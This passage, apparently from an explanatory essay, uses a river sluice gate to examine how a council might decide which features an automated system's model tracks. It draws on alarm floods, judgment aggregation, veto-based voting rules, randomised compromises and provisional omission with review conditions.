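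Real monitors are rarely independent, because one fault can set off many of them at once. In July 1994, lightning upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the operators faced hours of alarms, estimated at more than one every two or three seconds, and failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel overfilled and the plant exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. That is about 25 times the rate that IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, gives as an example of an "alarm flood", which is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists other failures, including a valve that was shut while the control system showed it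 as open, but also concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

Adding a feature to the gate's objective, rather than to its alarms, can do a different kind of damage. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on a result from economics that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others, as when teachers who are paid by test results spend their lessons on test practice. If the gate earns points for the eggs a camera counts on one patch of gravel, it may protect that patch by sending the fast water over another.

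Tracking whatever anyone names is a good policy for a list of things to investigate, where people disagree about facts and can check them easily. It helps much less with moral disagreements. When heavy rain forces a choice between protecting the eggs and protecting the cellars, a model that tracks both can predict both losses, but the council still has to decide which loss to accept.

### Who has to prove what

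HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm be useful and relevant to the operator, with a defined response. By that standard, the anglers would have to say what the operator should do when the gravel shifts, such as slowing the release. This puts a modest burden of proof on whoever wants to add a feature. The council could instead put the burden on whoever wants to leave one out, much as Zhang and colleagues' robot treated every feature as locked until its user freed it.

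It matters who carries the burden of proof, because there is often too little evidence to prove anything and the side that carries it will usually lose. In the earlier example, the anglers wanted a camera if the chance of losing a season's eggs was above 1 per cent, and the company only if it was above 10 per cent. Suppose the council asks the company to show, from the gate's record alone and with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance is below 1 per cent. If the true chance were exactly 1 per cent, the probability of n seasons without a loss would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at 299 seasons, so the company would need a record at least that long with no losses. Even a 10 per cent limit would take 29 seasons. The anglers would do no better if they had to prove that the risk was high, since their most convincing evidence would be that the eggs had already been lost.

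Engineers can do better than wait, for instance by testing a scale model or studying other gates. The company is in the best position to pay for this because it runs the gate, holds the release records and saves money if the safety model stays simple. That is a good reason to make the company prove that a feature is safe to omit. But a river has endless features that could be described, and no company could prove this for all of them.

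The council can split the burden of proof. Anyone who wants a feature tracked would have to describe a way the gate could affect it and a response that would help. An angler might be able to do this in an evening. The company would then have to track the feature or show that leaving it out is safe. The standard for showing this should be higher when the possible harm is large or hard to undo.

This works for disagreements about what the gate does. It doesn't help with a householder who already agrees that the gate destroys the eggs but doesn't care, because there is nothing left to prove.

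### Majority voting

A panel can settle by vote whether the eggs matter, but problems arise when it votes on that question and the facts together. A feature is directly relevant only if the system can affect it and the effect matters. Suppose three panel members each judge whether the system can affect the gravel and whether that effect matters, and then say whether to track the gravel.

| Panel member | Can the gate damage the gravel? | Would the damage matter? | Track the gravel? |
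|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Householder | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's answers are consistent, the panel votes two to one that the gate can damage the gravel, two to one that the damage would matter, and two to one against tracking it. Only the angler belongs to both of the first two majorities.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that a contract was valid and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual opinions, give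 every person the same influence, and treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on what its members think about that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem with similar conditions, under which the only possible rules are dictatorships, where one person's opinions always become the group's.

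In practice, groups give up one of the conditions. The panel could vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows from them, in which case it would track the gravel. If it voted only on the last column, it would not. Voting on the premises is more cautious, because anything that wins a majority in the last column must also win one on each premise, so the panel would track everything it would have tracked by voting on the last column, and sometimes more.

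Voting on the premises can also produce a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that it is worth buying only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two to one and the guard is approved, although all three employees reject it. They are spending their own wages, so it is hard to justify overruling them. The case for voting on the premises is stronger when a panel decides about a river on behalf of a town, because the panel owes other people its reasons.

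The panel has a better way to resolve the dilemma over the gravel, because one of the premises is factual and someone can test it by measuring the flow there. If the gate can damage the gravel and the engineer accepts the result, the engineer will vote for tracking, which then wins two to one. If the gate can't damage it, all three will vote against tracking. The dilemma arises only when both questions are open, so settling the factual one leaves an ordinary vote on whether the eggs matter.

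When nobody can measure the answer in time, a vote on the facts may still be informative. If eleven people are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time. But if the question is misleading and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right just 25 per cent of the time. People who have all read the same leaflet will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority of eleven such people will be only a little more reliable than one of them.

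With more than two options, the outcome can depend on how the organisers count the votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Here, three features of the river replace the paper's lettered options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cellars | Gravel | Current speed |
| 4 | Cellars | Current speed | Gravel |
| 9 | Gravel | Current speed | Cellars |
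| 4 | Current speed | Cellars | Gravel |
| 2 | Current speed | Gravel | Cellars |

If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, current speed wins with 25 points to 24 for gravel and 20 for cellars. If the organisers instead eliminate the feature with the fewest first choices, current speed, and transfer its votes, cellars beat gravel by 12 votes to 11. A third method is to compare the features in pairs, which produces the same circle as in the earlier example with three voters, and then drop the narrowest victory. That victory is cellars over gravel, so gravel wins.

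An organiser who chose the method after seeing the ballots could therefore choose the winner, so the town should settle on a method beforehand. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that people should also decide democratically how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

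A panel can avoid contradictions by requiring larger majorities. List and Pettit report that if there are k questions and the panel accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, it will never contradict itself. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one accepted claim, so even if all the rejections come from different people, at least one member accepts every claim the panel accepts. Since that member's opinions are consistent, the panel's accepted claims are too. With three questions, a panel of ten needs seven votes for each claim.

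A rule that requires seven votes out of ten may produce no decision. If six people want to track the gravel and four don't, neither side has enough votes, and the outcome depends on which side had the burden of proof.

A simple majority is a reasonable way to settle a moral question when everyone has about the same amount at stake. It is much harder to defend when the outvoted people are the ones who would bear the loss, such as losing their fish.

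### Consent and veto

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look for rules that give such a minority some power to block an option. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they accept. The vote determines which options are acceptable, and somebody chooses among those later. All of the options may pass, or none of them. ARIA funded the work as part of its research on combining safety preferences.

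Dong and colleagues give three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Each reason has its own rule. The rule for sufficient support is a threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others and meet a few basic fairness conditions.

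But a threshold can't distinguish scattered complaints from a strong objection shared by a group. Suppose ten townspeople are considering ten candidate feature lists for the gate's model. One list tracks only the water level in the cellars. Eight people accept it, while the other two, both anglers, reject it and rank it last. The list still easily passes a 50 per cent threshold.

The disapproval veto core, Dong and colleagues' rule for protecting minorities, gives a different result. Under this rule, a group S out of n voters can block an option if every member rejects it and

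(share of all options that every member of S prefers to it) > 1 − |S|/n,

where |S| is the size of the group. With ten people and ten lists, a group of k people must all prefer at least 11 − k other lists. The two anglers need nine, and they have nine, so they block the cellars-only list. One angler alone would need ten, and there are only nine other lists. If the second angler disliked some other list even more, the pair would have at most eight lists that they both preferred, and the cellars-only list would pass.

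Dong and colleagues prove that any rule meeting certain conditions blocks at least every option that the disapproval veto core blocks. For every rejected option, it must be possible to name the groups responsible. In a completely polarised electorate, a minority must be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. Whether a group can block an option must depend only on that group's opinions, and the group must still be able to block it if a member comes to prefer more of the alternatives to that option, or to accept more of them.

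The veto core can pass an option that hardly anyone accepts, because people who reject it for different reasons may never form a group that can block it. Dong and colleagues address this with the approval-weighted veto core, which replaces n in the formula with the number of people who accept the option, so that options with less support are easier to block. The table compares the two rules for ten people and ten lists, assuming that everyone outside the group trying to block a list accepts it.

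| People who reject the list | Other lists they must all prefer: disapproval veto core | Other lists they must all prefer: approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (impossible) | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

Under the approval-weighted version, one angler can block the list they rank last, and a majority can block any list it rejects. Dong and colleagues prove that every option that passes is acceptable to at least half the voters, and that a minority of s out of n voters has veto power s/(n − s), which is close to its share of the population when s is small.

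The approval-weighted version also ensures that an extra voter who rejects a list can never help it pass, which can happen under the original rule. Suppose two anglers among 19 voters both rank the same list last out of ten. The original rule lets them block it. If a twentieth voter joins who also rejects that list but dislikes several others more, the anglers fall just short of the required share and can no longer block it.

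Dong and colleagues address the third reason, that a clearly better option exists, by comparing options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of one option over another if they accept it and reject the other, or if they reject both but prefer it. The options that remain are those that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If everyone accepts at least one option in common, the options that remain are exactly those that everyone accepts. Applying this test to the options that survive the approval-weighted veto core deals with all three reasons.

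A further theorem describes the original veto core as a game in which voters have equal budgets for eliminating options. An option's vulnerability to being blocked can then be measured by how far everyone's budget would have to grow or shrink before a group could only just block it. Dong and colleagues also found a fast way to calculate this measure.

The researchers tested the rules on five datasets: rankings of AI answers from OpenAI's CoVal project, preferences from the Moral Machine, a survey about kidney patients, surveys from nine elections, and 600 simulated votes. In 50 of the 319 CoVal cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, a 50 per cent threshold passed options that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. The disapproval veto core avoided this, but in every election survey and every kidney case it passed at least one option that most voters rejected. In the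 median election survey, only 4 per cent of voters accepted the least popular option it passed.

The approval-weighted version made neither mistake, as the theorems guarantee. Before the researchers added the pairwise test, it often passed inferior options when everyone accepted something else. With the test, hardly more than one option remained in a typical kidney case. The kidney and Moral Machine results are less direct evidence about consent, because the researchers used the weights people gave to different features to calculate which options they would accept.

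Whoever chooses the candidate lists can undermine these vetoes. Suppose the water company replaces the cellars-only list with five nearly identical versions, making 14 lists. The anglers reject all five and think them equally bad, so they prefer only the other nine lists to each. To block any of the five, they would have to prefer twelve lists to it under the original rule, or eleven under the approval-weighted one, so all five pass. Voters can also cheat by ranking a list lower than they honestly would, a problem Dong and colleagues leave for later work.

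A veto makes most sense for a moral disagreement in which a minority would bear most of the harm. It works poorly for factual disputes, because two people who wrongly believe that a feature list will cause the dam to burst can block the list as easily as two anglers who are right about the eggs. The council should investigate factual claims before anyone votes.

### A mix that everyone accepts

Many parties already have a veto over some AI release decisions, since failing a single safety or legal check can stop a release. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, ask whether a random mix of options can satisfy everyone when no single option does. For instance, a company might send 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and the rest to a more robust one.

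Suppose the gate's model can include only one of three features, and the controller picks one at random before each release. The scores and minimums below come from an example by Choo and colleagues, with the river added.

| Stakeholder | Track cellars | Track gravel | Track current speed | Minimum acceptable | Average under the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
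| Angler | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Boat owner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Somebody rejects each feature on its own. The angler rejects cellars, the boat owner rejects gravel and the householder rejects current speed. But if the controller tracks cellars for 25 per cent of releases, gravel for 60 per cent and current speed for 15 per cent, the householder's average is

0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64,

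and the other two also end up above their minimums.

People don't have to state these numbers, because an algorithm proposes mixes and they answer yes or no. An even split between cellars and gravel would give the angler an average of 0.6, so the angler says no. Three-quarters gravel would give 0.8, so the angler says yes. The algorithm then tries mixes between those two until it finds that the angler wants gravel for at least 62.5 per cent of releases in a mix of those two features. It needs to work out these limits only for people who reject a mix it has proposed, which can avoid many questions in a large town.

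Sometimes no mix of options satisfies everyone. For example, if two people insist on different options, each for at least 60 per cent of the time, the shares would have to add up to more than 100 per cent. Choo and colleagues consider such a result useful because it shows that the menu of options is inadequate. The council should then stop looking for a compromise and ask the engineers for a model that can include both features. With m options, if no mix satisfies everyone, there is always a group of at most m people whose demands cannot all be met, so the council can identify where the conflict is.

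Giving everyone a veto rewards bluffing. If the angler falsely claimed a minimum of 0.8, the mix would have to shift towards gravel, for instance to 15, 72.5 and 12.5 per cent. But if the angler claimed 0.9, no mix would satisfy everyone, and the angler could lose a deal that was good enough.

The method also assumes that people judge a mix by its average. This is reasonable for frequent, minor harms from which people recover, such as noise, but less so for losing a season's eggs. Under the mix in the table, 40 per cent of releases ignore the gravel, which is 20 releases if the gate makes 50 a season. If each of those 20 has a 5 per cent chance of washing away the eggs, the chance of losing them during the season is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The other releases protect the gravel but can't restore lost eggs. An angler who accepted the mix based on its average for one release might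 well reject it for a whole season.

People accept small risks of permanent harm when they drive or agree to an operation, but patients can usually learn how large the risk is, they expect to benefit, and they can refuse. To fairly ask anyone to accept an average when a harm is irreversible, the council would have to offer something similar. It would have to tell the anglers the chance of loss over the whole season and let those who would bear the loss turn the mix down. Trout and future residents can't refuse, and a proxy shouldn't gamble on their behalf. The safer course is to remove every option that risks a permanent loss and draw lots only among the rest.

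Mixing is therefore best for disagreements about how to share recoverable losses. It doesn't resolve disputes about facts. The angler may think the gate can damage the gravel while the engineer thinks it can't. Tracking the gravel 60 per cent of the time would then leave the eggs exposed if the angler is right and waste money if the engineer is right.

### Provisional omission

The council may not have to decide once and for all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts, which leave things out for similar reasons. Contract writers can't foresee everything, don't want to pay lawyers to cover every case, and leave out terms that no court could check. Sometimes they also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or rely on a judge or another third party to fill it.

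A council can similarly omit a feature by stating the conditions that make the omission acceptable and reopening the decision when one of them fails. An agreement about the gravel might look like this.

| The gravel stays off the list while | Who checks | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stay below an agreed speed | The council, from the gate's log | The gate returns to slow releases |
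| Surveys find no eggs within reach of the gate | A biologist | The council reconsiders before the next spawning season |
| The controller gains no new abilities | An outside engineer | The omission lapses until someone has reviewed it |
| Nobody downstream objects | The council's clerk | The council hears the objection |
| Less than a year has passed | The council's clerk | The omission ends unless the council renews it |

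The first three conditions concern facts and resemble the monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues would use to check a self-driving car's assumptions. The fourth allows for changes in what people care about. The fifth gives people a regular occasion to name features that nobody has named yet. The three-week limit on the first ban on moving Cumbrian sheep had a similar benefit, because the government soon had to decide again.

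Conditions like these matter more for a machine than for a person. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot carrying boxes knocks over a vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a person hired for the same job would walk around it, knowing that law and custom fill in what the contract left out. They want AI systems that can consult such outside norms, but a sluice gate currently can't. A human gatekeeper who saw dead fish would probably stop and ask somebody, whatever the instructions said.

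The research on contracts also suggests how an agreement to reopen a decision can fail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to use that right. If only the water company can read the gate's log, the anglers' right to reopen the decision is of little use. The research also finds that the first contract sets the terms for bargaining over the next. If the company builds a gate with nowhere to mount a camera and no spare input in its software, it can later argue, truthfully, that tracking the gravel would be too expensive. The council should insist from the start on a design that leaves room to add the feature later.

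Somebody also has to decide how to run the gate while the council is still arguing. The council would do better to agree in advance on a cautious setting, such as slow releases whenever the cellars aren't in danger, than to use economists' standard answer for gaps in contracts between business partners. That answer gives control to the partner whose decisions outside the contract most affect their joint profit. At the river that would probably be the water company, but the eggs don't appear in its profits.

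The main weakness of provisional omission is the delay in noticing that an omitted feature has started to matter. Suppose the council surveys the gravel once a year, and the trout move back within reach of the gate halfway between surveys. At one release a week, 26 releases pass before anyone finds out. If each release has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the eggs, the chance of losing them before the next survey is 74 per cent. With monthly surveys, about two releases would typically pass, and the chance would be about 10 per cent.

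Provisional omission therefore works well for factual uncertainty when the harm is slow or repairable. It can also keep the peace in a moral dispute, since the losing side knows when it will next be heard, but it doesn't settle who is right. When the harm would be quick and permanent, the council can instead track the gravel from the beginning and drop it after, say, three seasons, provided that the surveys have found no eggs and nobody has given a reason to keep looking.
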